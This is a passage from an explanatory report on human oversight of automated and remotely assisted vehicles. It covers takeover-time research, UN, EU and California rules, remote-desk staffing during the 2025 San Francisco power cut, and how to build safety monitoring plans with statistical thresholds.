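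Some system failures occur without a request for the human to take over. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* defines a "fallback-ready user" as someone in the driver's seat who is receptive to both requests to intervene and evident system failures. Anyone who tests such users therefore needs two kinds of trial, one in which the car requests a takeover and one in which it visibly fails without requesting one. In the second kind, timing has to start when a person could first have noticed the failure.

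### What the experiments measured

Most takeover experiments use driving simulators, where researchers can create a hazard without endangering anyone. In 2013 Christian Gold and colleagues gave distracted drivers in a simulator either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. The drivers with five seconds acted sooner but generally handled the situation less well. A company should therefore check what the drivers did before treating a fall in average takeover time as good news.

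In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control when nothing was wrong, as they might before leaving a motorway. The participants monitored the system in one drive and read a magazine in the other. The median takeover time was about 4.6 seconds when they were monitoring and 6.1 when they were reading, but individual times ranged from about 2 seconds to almost 26. These times were much longer than those in most earlier experiments, which had used urgent hazards. Some drivers may have been slow because they had no reason to hurry.

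Both experiments measured how soon people took control. Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to Manual*, also measured how long drivers took to drive steadily afterwards. In one condition the automation switched off at regular intervals, and in the other it switched off when drivers had looked away from the road for too long. Steering was more stable when drivers could predict the switch, but they took around 35 to 40 seconds to steady it in both conditions. A driver who takes the wheel in two seconds may therefore still be driving badly half a minute later, which takeover time doesn't measure.

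Simulator results are better evidence of how takeover times vary with the task and the warning than of how long a particular driver will take on a real road. Participants know they are in an experiment, usually expect something to happen within the hour, and can't get hurt. A fallback user on a real motorway may not have seen a takeover request for weeks. Expecting a request probably makes participants faster, and the lack of danger may make some of them slower, but it's hard to say how large either effect is.

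### Why the slowest responses matter most

Suppose two handover designs are each tested on 100 people. With the first, 95 people take control in 3 seconds and five take 8 seconds. With the second, everyone takes 4 seconds. The first design has the better average, at 3.25 seconds, but a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 240 metres in 8 seconds, compared with 90 metres in 3.

Suppose a lorry has broken down 200 metres ahead when the car requests a takeover, and the failed software does not slow the car. Users of the second design have 80 metres left when they take control, and hard braking on a dry road can stop the car in about 65. The 95 quick users of the first design have 110 metres left, but the five slow ones would need 240 metres to reach the brake, so all five hit the lorry at full speed. The second design is therefore safer here, even though its average takeover time is worse.

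An average can also leave out the worst cases. If 5 people out of 100 never respond and the car eventually stops by itself, they have no takeover time, so the average covers only the other 95 and may be a reassuring 3 seconds. A useful result therefore includes the number of people who did not respond, the time within which 95% or 99% did, and the slowest response. When Boeing designed the 737 MAX, it relied on an assumption about how quickly pilots would respond. Such an assumption is dangerous if it describes a typical pilot but the design depends on nearly every pilot responding that quickly.

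Small experiments reveal little about rare slow responses. If none of 26 drivers takes longer than 30 seconds to recover control, the true share of drivers who would take that long could still be as high as 11%, at 95% confidence. To show that fewer than one takeover in 1,000 is that slow, a company would need about 3,000 takeovers with no slow ones. Repeated takeovers by the same few people would provide less evidence, because a person who is quick once is likely to be quick again.

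Only cars in service will produce numbers like these, and their logs are fairly crude. The data storage system (DSSAD) required by the UN lane-keeping rule records times to the nearest second. If the log shows four seconds between a request and an override, the real interval could be between three and five seconds, a difference of 60 metres at motorway speed. This is precise enough to identify drivers who took 20 seconds to respond, but not to determine whether a new warning sound shortens the response by half a second.

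### How UN rules time the handover

UN Regulation 157 on automated driving allows for a slow response from the user. After a takeover request, the car keeps driving. It must escalate the warning within 4 seconds, and if the user hasn't responded, it may start a minimal risk manoeuvre no sooner than 10 seconds after the request. A severe failure can justify starting the manoeuvre immediately.

Ten seconds is longer than the median takeover time in either of Eriksson and Stanton's conditions, but their slowest driver needed about 26 seconds. Under the UN rule, that driver's car would already be slowing to a stop. This is much better than having nobody in control, but a car stopped in a motorway lane is a hazard to the traffic behind it. A record of handovers should count these stops as well as the successful takeovers.

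China has adopted the same backstop. According to GlobalAutoRegs, under the country's mandatory standard GB 44721:2026, a system that depends on a fallback user must make a minimum risk manoeuvre if the user fails to take over. The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

Several of the October 2026 proposals to amend Regulation 185 and its global counterpart affect when the clock starts and stops, according to GlobalAutoRegs:

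- An advance notice telling the user to prepare would not count as the start of the handover.
- If the user asks to drive, the system would begin a handover only if it judged the user available.
- Warnings would use more than one sense, such as sound and sight, and continue until the handover ended. They would escalate if the user was not re-engaging in a handover that the system had started.
- The system would reduce its control gradually as the user took over, and could increase it again if the vehicle's response became unsafe.
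- If time ran out before the user was "suitably engaged", the system would end the handover and bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. If the user had started the handover, it could go back to driving instead. Either way, it would promptly tell the user why.

The proposal on advance notices is sensible, but it will make some takeover times look shorter. Suppose a car warns its user that a handover is coming, requests a takeover 20 seconds later and gets a steering input 3 seconds after that. The official takeover time would be 3 seconds, even though the user had 23 seconds to get ready. A car that gave no notice could record the same takeover time, but its user would have had only 3 seconds to get ready. The log therefore needs to record the times of both the notice and the takeover request.

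Gradual transfer of control would make the end of the handover harder to identify. The user and the software would both steer for a few seconds, so the user's first effective input would no longer mark the moment when the user took charge. To determine who steered a car into a barrier, investigators would need to know how much control each had at each instant, which a single "system deactivated" entry would not show.

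The definition of "suitably engaged" determines when the system may hand over control. The drafters' amendment of May 2026, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, refers to gaze directed at "the" area relevant to the driving task, while the October proposal would accept gaze at several areas. That seems closer to how people drive, since a driver about to change lanes should look in the mirrors. The proposal's strongest part is its requirement for an appropriate response to the handover, because it tests what the user does. An appropriate response will be hard to define on an empty, straight road, where doing almost nothing is correct.

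None of this helps a supervising driver, who must notice problems without being asked to take over. In January 2026 a UN working party endorsed rules that let assisted-driving systems overtake without the driver's explicit confirmation, according to the European Transport Safety Council's (ETSC) *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026). On motorways, the driver's hands can be off the wheel. ETSC regards the technology as risky, and takeover times partly support this view. A driver with both hands in their lap has to return them to the wheel before steering, and also has to recognise when an overtaking manoeuvre the car started is a mistake.

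### The remote version

When a driverless car requests help from a remote assistant, the sequence is longer:

1. The question and the camera images travel to the desk.
2. The request waits until an assistant is free.
3. The assistant looks at the scene and works out what is happening.
4. The assistant answers.
5. The answer travels back.
6. The car checks the answer and acts on it, or rejects it.

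The two network steps get most of the political attention. Senator Edward J. Markey asked companies for their *latency*, the time information takes to travel between the vehicle and the desk. The table gives the one-way figures his office published, with a dash where it published none.

| Company | Average, one way | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 milliseconds | 500 milliseconds |
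| Waymo, US staff | 150 milliseconds | – |
| Waymo, overseas staff | 250 milliseconds | – |
| Nuro | 200 milliseconds | – |
| Motional | 300 milliseconds to the desk, 80 back | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 milliseconds |
| Aurora | – | – |
| Tesla | – | – |

One-way figures understate the delay for a person who has to see something and respond. At Motional, the images take 300 milliseconds to arrive and the response takes 80 to return, a total of 380. If May Mobility's worst-case delay applied in both directions, the network alone would add one second, during which a car at 30 metres per second travels 30 metres.

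For a remote driver, a delay that long is serious because the driver would be steering by an old picture and each correction would arrive late. Tesla limits remote driving to 10 mph, which reduces how far the car travels during the delay. At that speed it moves about 4.5 metres per second. But Tesla gave the senator no latency figure, so outsiders can't check whether the limit suits its network.

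Network delay is a much smaller part of the response time when a remote assistant is advising a stopped car. Suppose the images take 0.2 seconds to arrive, the request waits 5 seconds, the assistant spends 10 seconds understanding the scene and 3 answering, and the answer takes 0.2 seconds to return. The network accounts for 0.4 of the 18.4 seconds, or about 2%. Giving the assistant a clearer picture might save several seconds, compared with 0.2 seconds from halving the network delay.

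The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that "every second — or millisecond — counts" when a car needs guidance in a dangerous situation. That would be right if the car depended on the guidance to avoid a collision, but no remote assistant could reliably provide it in time, even with a perfect network, because understanding the scene takes too long. The office also asks whether an outdated image could explain the remote worker's error about the school bus in Austin. An ordinary delay of a quarter of a second could explain it only if the bus's signals had changed during that delay. A frozen picture, an unusually long delay, or a simple misreading would be a better explanation.

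Average latency also leaves out messages that never arrive. Several companies told the office that a car that can't reach its remote assistance desk in time will often enter a minimal risk condition, typically by pulling over. The office objects that this assumes the car can do so without help. The objection is reasonable because the car may be most likely to need advice where pulling over is hardest. A test of remote assistance should therefore cut the connection at difficult moments and record where the car ends up.

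### How many assistants are enough

The waiting time depends mainly on staffing. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, each car makes two requests an hour, and each request takes 30 seconds of an assistant's time. One assistant can handle 120 requests an hour, so 20 assistants can handle 2,400, more than the 2,000 the fleet makes. That is one assistant for every 50 cars, fairly close to the one for every 43 that Waymo reported.

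Requests don't arrive at even intervals, so the desk's margin is less comfortable than it seems. If requests arrive at random and their lengths vary as queueing theory usually assumes, about a third will find all 20 assistants busy. The average wait is only about 3 seconds, but roughly one request in 80, or about 25 an hour, will wait more than 30 seconds. A company could truthfully report that it answers requests within seconds on average while hundreds of cars a day waited more than half a minute.

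If a citywide event triples requests to 6,000 an hour, the desk can still answer only 2,400, so the backlog grows by 3,600 an hour, or 60 a minute. At that rate, about 300 cars are waiting after five minutes.

In practice the backlog would level off, because stalled cars don't make new requests while they wait for an answer. With these figures, the fleet would settle at about 400 cars driving and 600 waiting, and each request would take about 15 minutes to clear. If demand then returned to normal, the desk would still need roughly 40 minutes to work through the queue.

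This assumes every waiting car needs an answer. If cars resolve most requests by themselves, as Waymo's usually do, the queue will be much shorter. But the emergency could make each request harder to answer. If assistants needed 45 seconds instead of 30, they could handle only 1,600 requests an hour, too few even for an ordinary day.

Extra staff would help, but handling 6,000 requests an hour at 30 seconds each would take at least 50 assistants, 30 of whom would have little to do on most days. It would usually be cheaper to have the cars request less help during a surge, if they can do so safely, or to take some cars off the road early. The company has to choose its approach in advance and show that it works. The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a driverless fleet's safety case to include a summary of remote-assistance response times and of what triggers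 a request. A summary based on quiet days would be a poor guide to response times in a city-wide emergency.

### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power failure knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that the failure affected 130,000 customers at one point, and videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

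Waymo's cars had a rule to treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a car may also occasionally request a confirmation to make sure its choice is the safest. The power cut produced a "concentrated spike" in these requests and a backlog. Some answers came late, which added to congestion on streets that were already overwhelmed.

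On an ordinary day, a broken traffic light affects a few cars, and asking a person to confirm takes very little effort. During a power cut, cars all over the city need confirmation at once. A company that planned its staffing from average demand, even with a generous margin, could have too few people to respond because the requests all have the same cause.

Waymo also reported that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. This is good evidence that the cars could usually handle the junctions, but poor evidence about recovery time, because a car that crossed after a long wait could count as a success. The distribution of waits would help, including the number of cars still stuck after one, five and fifteen minutes.

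Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure". Waymo's account partly supports this, since there were too few people to answer the cars' requests. But the software created that demand through its requests for confirmation, and Waymo responded partly by changing the software. Smart Cities Dive reported that the company was rolling out an update to give its cars more context about regional power cuts. It seems fairer to say that the cars and the response desk failed as one system, although each part worked more or less as intended.

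On the night, Waymo directed its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to depots in waves. That was a sensible way to cut demand, but some stopped cars blocked one another. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that clearing such a jam may require moving the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the company treats each car as a separate case. An assistant may give car A the right answer within seconds, but A still can't move if car B is in front of it and last in the queue. The street then takes longer to recover than any one session log would show.

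Koopman also argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should require some proof that a fleet could handle an earthquake. An earthquake would be a harder test because it might damage roads and phone networks when people urgently needed both. A company can't rehearse one on real streets, but it could send a desk thousands of simulated requests, cut some of its connections and measure how much response times increase.

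Two proposals from October 2026 would bring these situations into the UN rules. The European Commission suggested an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures, and the United Kingdom raised possible requirements for how a vehicle performs when expected remote support does not come, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The British proposal is the most relevant to San Francisco. A car that stops and waits for an answer may be safe if the answer takes 10 seconds, but a row of cars waiting 15 minutes can block a fire engine.

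### Getting a stopped car moving

Once a car has stopped, its occupants may be reasonably safe, and the delay matters mostly to other people. California's 2026 rules treat such delays as a separate problem. The text adopted by the California DMV requires companies with a driverless testing permit to report vehicle *immobilisations* every month. For each one, the company gives the date, time, place and speed limit, and the number of minutes the vehicle was stopped before a human drove it, either at the scene or remotely. The company also states how it tried to move the car and what finally worked, such as a remote assistant's command, an employee, a firefighter or a tow truck.

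Several entries on the form would have been useful in San Francisco. Companies must state whether the car was blocking an emergency vehicle or a police or fire station, interfering with an emergency scene, or standing on rail tracks. They must also report whether several of their cars were immobilised together, within 50 metres of one another, and blocking a lane. A company that later applies to deploy its cars commercially must summarise the previous 12 months' immobilisations in its application, so a poor record can count against it.

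The reported time is less useful. Suppose a car stops at 6:00 p.m. and requests help at once. An assistant answers at 6:12 but can't get it moving, and an employee drives it away at 6:40. The report will show 40 minutes, with remote assistance among the attempts. It won't show that the car waited 12 minutes for an answer, so the state can't tell whether the company needs more assistants or more employees to retrieve cars.

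The form also has a gap when the assistant succeeds, because it measures the time until a human drives the vehicle, and a remote assistant doesn't drive it. If the assistant's command gets the car moving at 6:12, the form has a category for how the car moved but no clear rule for when the 12-minute measurement ends, so companies might fill in that field differently. Adding the times of the request, the first answer and the first movement would fix both problems, and the desk's log should already contain them.

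California has a separate standard for emergency officials. Since 1 July 2026, a company applying for or renewing a permit to test light driverless vehicles has had to certify that its emergency phone line will pick up within 30 seconds. An official beside the car must also be able to reach someone within 30 seconds through the car's two-way voice device. The person who answers must have "situational awareness" of the vehicle, so someone who only takes messages would not satisfy the rule. The company must also have staff who can immobilise the car, let the official move it or make it move as the official directs.

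The 30-second limit covers only the time until someone answers. If a firefighter gets through in 20 seconds and the car blocks the hose for another six minutes, the company has still met the limit. Similarly, when officials order cars out of an emergency area, the company has two minutes to send the instruction to its fleet, but the cars may take longer to leave. These limits are still worthwhile, because a firefighter can't direct a car until someone answers, and a company can't control how long it takes to clear a crowded street. But they measure only how quickly the company responds, so measuring the recovery requires a separate record of when the car moved.

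The emergency line also has to work when the ordinary queue is backed up. If the same 20 assistants answer both the cars and the fire service, a power cut will overload them when officials are most likely to call. The company could reserve some staff for the emergency line or put its calls at the front of the queue, and then test the 30-second limit while simulated requests overload the desk.

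## What a monitoring plan contains and when it triggers action

A monitoring plan sets out in advance which figures matter, which values should cause concern and who must then do what. Without one, a company can measure waiting times at its remote desk every day without anyone having to act when they get worse. Before the Tempe crash, Uber had video of its test drivers but seldom watched it. People agree on a limit more easily before they know the result, because afterwards a manager who wants to keep the cars running can usually explain a bad month as an exception.

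### The parts of a plan

In Austin, a remote worker wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals. A plan that covered this kind of mistake would state:

- the *safety claim* it tests, such as "assistants recognise a loading school bus at least 99 times in 100";
- the *indicator*, here the share of school-bus questions that assistants answer wrongly;
- the *data source*, which could be the desk's session log checked against the car's video;
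- the *exposure measure*, here the number of school-bus questions, because ten mistakes in 100 questions are much worse than ten in 10,000;
- the *baseline*, or the result the company expects when nothing is wrong;
- the *threshold* at which someone must act;
- the *reviewer*, preferably someone whose bonus doesn't depend on keeping cars on the road;
- the *deadline* for the reviewer's decision;
- the *action*, which might be retraining, keeping cars off school routes at certain hours, or stopping the service.

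The action needs the most precise wording. "The safety team will consider appropriate measures" does not commit anyone to act. The reviewer also needs the authority to order the action without permission from the people who would lose revenue. The plan should also specify what evidence would end a restriction, because otherwise complaints alone may be enough to end it.

Under UL 4600, a voluntary US standard for the safety of autonomous products, each safety performance indicator (SPI) tests a claim in the company's safety case. If an SPI crosses its threshold, the claim is no longer supported, and the company has to fix the system or change the argument. The number of trips per day can't be an SPI, because no value of it would contradict a safety claim. The company chooses its own thresholds, so even a weak safety case can have indicators that never cross them.

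### Leading and lagging indicators

A *lagging* indicator records outcomes, such as crashes and injuries. A *leading* indicator records things that tend to precede them, such as near misses. For human oversight, leading indicators include wrong answers that hurt nobody and the hit rate in planted-fault tests. TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting*, which advises the UK on how a regulator could measure safety, argues that a single measure based on traffic statistics is not enough and recommends combining both kinds of indicator.

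Lagging indicators measure the outcomes people care about most, but the worst outcomes are too rare for their rates to be estimated quickly. If a fleet's true rate is *r* deaths per hour, the chance of seeing none in *n* hours is *e*^(−*rn*). That chance is 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* hours without a death, the true rate could still be that high, at 95% confidence. The same rule works for miles.

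The European Commission suggests an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours for driverless vehicles entering the market, based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. To show that it meets this limit, a fleet would need about 30 million hours without a death. That would take 500 cars, each driving 16 hours a day, just over ten years, or about 16 years if there were a single death. Most of the software versions in the sample would be long out of use by then.

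Leading indicators give results sooner, but a company has to show that they are related to harm. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the Commission presented a test of two candidate indicators to the UN drafting group in October 2026. The candidates were *distance headway*, the distance to the vehicle in front, and *time to collision*, that distance divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. The test used 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a large US study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving.

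The test measured how well each indicator distinguished crashes from normal driving, using the *area under the curve*. The curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area is the probability that a randomly chosen crash scores as more dangerous on the indicator than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect indicator 1. Headway scored 0.883 and time to collision 0.832. Headway may have scored higher because a car following another too closely at the same speed isn't closing the gap, so it has no time to collision until the car in front brakes.

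These scores are respectable, but neither indicator is accurate enough to trigger action from a single reading. If the readings follow the bell curves used earlier for overseers, a score of 0.883 corresponds to a *d′* of about 1.7, slightly lower than Overseer B's. A threshold that flagged 5% of normal driving would then catch about half of the crashes. If one stretch of driving in 10,000 ended in a crash, the indicator would raise nearly 1,000 false alarms for each crash it caught. The indicator would be more useful for comparing one month of driving with the next.

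The test also provides very little evidence about human oversight. The volunteers were driving their own cars, with no remote assistants, and both indicators measure only how vehicles move. If the road beyond the school bus in Austin was clear, the car's headway would have looked normal as it passed. A supervising driver may even hide the system's errors from these indicators by braking early, which keeps the gap wide. A plan that relied on headway alone could then wrongly attribute the wide gap to the software.

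### How airlines monitor routine flights

Airlines have run this kind of monitoring for decades, with conventional automation. International standards require a *flight data analysis programme* for airliners above 27 tonnes, and many airlines call it flight data monitoring. It works roughly as follows:

1. The airline downloads the recorded data after each flight.
2. Software compares the flight with preset limits, such as the highest acceptable speed at 1,000 feet on the approach to landing.
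3. An analyst checks each breach, because a faulty sensor can look like a badly flown approach.
4. The safety team looks for patterns across flights. If it needs to know why something happened, a trusted person may speak to the crew in confidence.
5. The airline makes a change, then uses the same measure to see whether it worked.

Suppose 4% of approaches to one runway are too fast, compared with 1% elsewhere. If most of the fast approaches involve the same captain, that captain may need training. If they involve every crew, the procedure is more likely to be the cause, perhaps because controllers keep aircraft high until late in the approach. The airline can then brief its crews differently or ask for another route before a plane runs off the runway.

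Robotaxi companies could copy much of this. The airline measures ordinary flights as well as bad ones, so it always knows the exposure, and it sets its limits well short of an accident. The second step is harder to copy. A safe approach speed is known before the flight, so software can check it, but whether a remote assistant was right about a row of traffic cones depends on what was in the street, so someone usually has to look at the pictures. A remote desk therefore needs to pay people to review a sample of its answers every month.

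### What the rules ask for

According to GlobalAutoRegs, a co-chair of the group that drafted the UN's new rules on automated driving said in March 2026 that the rules rely more on the safety management system (SMS), the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the duty these rules create to monitor vehicles in service and report significant safety events. That duty won't bind anyone while Regulation 185 is still a draft.

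According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the drafters' guidance on applying the rules is now in a version dated 13 November 2026, and WP.29 could adopt it at its March 2027 session. The guidance covers monitoring through SPIs but, as an earlier draft stated, adds no requirements. In April the European Commission proposed deleting the word "expected" from an explanation of the manufacturer's SMS to avoid implying an obligation.

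The May draft of the guidance included reporting templates and thresholds that define a critical occurrence. These thresholds determine which events a manufacturer has to report. A company still has to set its own separate thresholds for restricting a service. By spring the drafters had settled their guidance on SPIs but were still working on metrics for vehicles that drive outside their permitted conditions.

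The standards that GlobalAutoRegs lists from a July proposal offer little help to a manufacturer looking for indicators of oversight. They cover driving performance, behavioural competencies and data logging, and none is specifically about remote assistance. The UN group's work list for its second phase includes leading metrics, in-service monitoring and remote assistance. The first meeting is due to begin in The Hague on 7 December 2026, and proposals are due by January 2029.

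The EU's rules for driverless vehicles treat safety-relevant interaction with a remote operator as a type of "non-critical occurrence". They also require the manufacturer's application to list the conditions that trigger a request for help. An authority could compare that list with the requests the vehicles make, and a large difference would be a good reason to ask questions. A separate text, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), covers systems that need a supervising driver and has its own section on monitoring.

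The EU AI Act requires a written post-market monitoring plan for high-risk AI. The provider must collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life and check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, which include human oversight. Because most of the Act's direct duties don't apply to AI in approved vehicles, this plan will matter mainly for systems such as traffic-signal control. For those systems, the company that sells the software has to write the plan, but the city's control room has the records of what its operators overrode. The company and the city will need to agree on who supplies what, preferably before the system goes live.

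Perren, Balcombe and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance*, set out a framework for the UK government that is clearer about who does what. They designed it for driverless pods and shuttles travelling at up to 20 mph, but intended it to work for other vehicles too. It has four main stages:

- The regulator sets a minimum list of things to monitor. The manufacturer adds whatever else is needed to test the claims in its own safety case.
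- The manufacturer writes an operating manual, and the company running the vehicles uses it to write a second safety case for its own service, including its own monitoring duties.
- Both monitor the vehicles in use. The manufacturer investigates events of interest, classifies them and looks for causes.
- The regulator examines regular reports for trends. It can impose sanctions, and if the company followed the rules but the rules were inadequate, it reviews the rules.

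This framework requires an immediate report of any injury collision and of any event that shows a safety case to be invalid, even if nobody was hurt. The second requirement is a good principle for human oversight. If a safety case assumes that assistants catch 85% of wrong suggestions and a test shows that they catch 60%, the regulator should hear about it before the missed errors injure someone.

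Perren and colleagues also warn that a vehicle's event-based recording has limitations, and propose additional ways to detect events. If a car's software assigns high confidence to a decision to drive past a school bus, the car may not record anything unusual. A complaint from the bus driver would then be better evidence than the car's log, so the plan should include complaints as a data source.

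### Telling a real change from chance

Suppose a reviewer normally finds 4 wrong answers a month in a sample from the remote desk. Even if nothing changes, some months will have 1 and others 7. If the errors are independent, the *Poisson distribution* gives the chance of finding exactly *k* in a month when the average is *m*:

- probability of *k* errors = *e*^(−*m*) × *m*^*k* / *k*!

With *m* = 4, the chance of 9 or more is about 2%. That threshold is sensible for one indicator, but a company with 20 such indicators would have a 35% chance of at least one false alarm in any month, and would get one every two or three months on average. After five false alarms in a year, staff may reasonably expect the sixth to be false.

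Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but more real problems go unnoticed. If tired assistants let the error rate double, the reviewer would find an average of 8 wrong answers a month.

| Threshold | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of noticing that errors have doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 9 or more in a month | 2.1% | 41% |
| 12 or more in a month | 0.1% | 11% |
| 20 or more in a quarter | 2.1% | 82% |

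The quarterly threshold is much better at distinguishing a real change from chance because it uses three times as much data, but the company may wait three months for a result. Reviewing three times as many answers each month would give the same accuracy without that wait, but it would cost three times as much. For most companies, choosing a threshold therefore partly means deciding how many reviewers to pay.

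Errors also tend to cluster. One confusing set of roadworks can produce six wrong answers in an afternoon, so a Poisson calculation will understate how often the count crosses the threshold by chance. The reviewer should first check whether the errors share a cause. If they do, the count is weaker evidence of a problem across the whole desk, but that cause needs attention at once.

For some events, the company should act after a single case rather than wait for statistics. If a car drives past a school bus that is loading, for example, a child could die if the company waits for a second case. The company has to accept that this threshold will sometimes make it restrict its service because of a freak occurrence.

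### When the baseline moves

All of these calculations assume that the expected number stays the same, but it often won't, because companies frequently change their routes and software.

Suppose the reviewer checks 2,000 answers a month, 1,600 from quiet suburbs and 400 from the city centre. Assistants get 1 answer in 1,000 wrong in the suburbs and 6 in 1,000 wrong in the centre, where the streets are harder to read. The reviewer should find, on average, 4 errors a month, 1.6 from the suburbs and 2.4 from the centre. The company then moves most of its cars to the centre, which now supplies 1,400 of the 2,000 answers. The expected total rises to 9, and the indicator crosses its threshold in more than half of all months, although no assistant is doing worse on any street. Moving cars from the centre to the suburbs could hide a real decline in the assistants' accuracy.

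Better software can also trigger an alarm. At the imaginary North desk, 21% of overrides were mistaken. If an update halves the software's errors, assistants will have half as many wrong suggestions to reject but will mistakenly reject about as many correct ones as before. The mistaken share of overrides then rises to 35%. A company that didn't know this might retrain its assistants because of a rise that the software improvement caused.

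One remedy is to keep a separate baseline for each area and type of question. Another is to run the old and new software side by side for a few weeks, on similar streets at similar hours. That gives the new version its own baseline and shows whether the update helped.

A company can abuse new baselines. If it lets the expected number of errors rise by 10% every quarter, the number will more than double in two years without any single change that looks large. The plan therefore also needs an upper limit that stays fixed when the baseline changes, based on how much harm the safety case allows.

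The outer limit for collisions usually comes from a comparison with human drivers, and it depends heavily on which drivers are chosen. The UN rules use a "competent and careful human driver". A July 2026 amendment to the guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would leave manufacturers to explain how they apply this standard, with no single approach presumed better, but would call for care in selecting and interpreting driver data. Perren and colleagues suggest comparing driverless fleets with professional drivers whose employers already report collisions and near misses under British schemes for commercial vehicles. This seems fairer than using an average of all motorists, which includes drunk drivers and teenagers, since a robotaxi mostly replaces a professional.

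### A sample plan for 500 robotaxis

Suppose a company runs 500 robotaxis for 16 hours a day at an average of 12 mph, or about 2.9 million miles a month. Each car sends a remote assistant one question an hour, or about 243,000 a month across the fleet. The software's suggested answers are wrong 2% of the time. Assistants catch 90% of the wrong ones and needlessly reject 0.5% of the correct ones, as at the North desk. All of these numbers are invented.

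| Safety claim | Indicator and source | Expected | First threshold | Second threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistants catch at least 85% of wrong suggestions | Planted faults caught, from the desk log | 360 of 400 a month | Under 348: retrain on the weakest question types | Under 340: cars avoid places that raise those questions |
| Few errors get through | Errors in 2,000 accepted answers, checked against video | 4 a month | 9: review 2,000 more | 12: close the areas or hours with most errors |
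| Assistants seldom reject good suggestions | Mistakes in 100 random rejections, checked against video | 21 a month | 30: check screens and training | 40: undo recent changes to the desk |
| Help arrives in time | Share of requests waiting over 30 seconds, live from the desk | 1 in 80 | 1 in 20 for ten minutes: call in more staff | 1 in 5 for ten minutes: accept no new trips and park cars in stages |
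| A car that loses its connection stops safely | Failures in planned disconnections at difficult places | 0 of 50 a month | None | 1: keep cars away from similar places |
| Cars stop for loading school buses | Violations, from car video and complaints | 0 | None | 1: keep cars off school routes at school times |
| Injuries stay within the safety case | Injury collisions, from cars, police and insurers | 6 a quarter | 12: outside review | A death or life-threatening injury: pause service in that city |

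The head of safety reviews every row and reports to the board, not to the manager of the taxi service. When a row crosses its first threshold, the head of safety has five working days to find the cause and begin the first action. If nobody can explain the result by then, the second action applies. The company must carry out a second action within two hours, but if requests are backing up, the desk's shift leader acts immediately. If two of the first three rows cross their second thresholds in the same month, the whole service stops because the safety case then has little evidence that the assistants are a safeguard.

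A restriction ends when the fix has passed a test and someone outside the taxi service has signed off on it. Every software release and every new area triggers a review of the expected values.

If nothing changes, the first thresholds for planted faults, accepted errors, mistaken rejections and injuries should together produce about one false alarm every 15 months, which is rare enough for people to take each one seriously.

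The plan relies mainly on planted faults to detect a drop in the assistants' hit rate. If that rate fell from 90% to 80%, uncaught errors would double. The review of accepted answers would have only a 41% chance of crossing its first threshold that month, but the planted-fault test would almost certainly cross its second. The review is still necessary because real cars make kinds of fault that the company hasn't thought to plant.

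The test is much less informative about individuals. If 40 assistants share the 400 planted faults equally, each gets ten a month. An assistant with a true hit rate of 90% will catch seven or fewer in about 7% of months, so roughly three good assistants would look poor every month. The company should combine several months of results before judging an individual.

The disconnection tests have a similar limitation. By the rule of three, 50 tests without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 6%. After a year without failures, that upper bound falls to 0.5%, provided the software hasn't changed in ways that affect how the cars stop.

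### Targets that discourage people from intervening

A monitoring plan can make oversight worse if its indicators become targets for staff. Suppose the company asks its assistants to reduce the override rate from 2.3% to 2%, because each override delays a passenger. They are no better at spotting errors than before, so the easiest way to comply is to accept more doubtful suggestions.

Under the bell-curve model, they would make about 525 fewer mistaken rejections a month but miss almost 190 more wrong suggestions. The change reduces overall harm only if missing a wrong suggestion is less than 2.8 times as harmful as a mistaken rejection, which is hard to believe when some of the wrong suggestions involve school buses. But the change would look like progress on the company's dashboard, which would show shorter delays and a lower override rate.

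Speed targets have much the same effect. Companies such as Waymo have good reason to measure handling time, since slow responses leave cars standing in the street. But if approving the software's plan takes three seconds and drawing a new path takes forty, a strict target for each assistant encourages them to approve the plan. It would be better to hold the company to a limit on waiting time, which it can meet by hiring more people, and to let each assistant take as long as a difficult scene requires.

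Airlines have faced a similar problem. A pilot approaching a runway too fast can abandon the landing and try again, which uses more fuel and delays the flight. If an airline counted these *go-arounds* against its pilots, some would land when they shouldn't. Many airlines therefore promise not to penalise pilots for go-arounds, although they still record them and may ask what led to them.

A remote desk could make the same promise for precautionary rejections. It could also set a lower limit on overrides, so that a month with unusually few triggers a review, as a month with unusually many does. Without a lower limit, the company might praise assistants for a low count when they had stopped paying attention.

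## Which incidents must be reported, and what is left out

Most reporting duties for road vehicles begin with a collision, a malfunction or a police officer's complaint. A remote assistant can approve the wrong thing without causing any of these, so a good monitoring plan will find wrong answers that nobody outside the company learns about.

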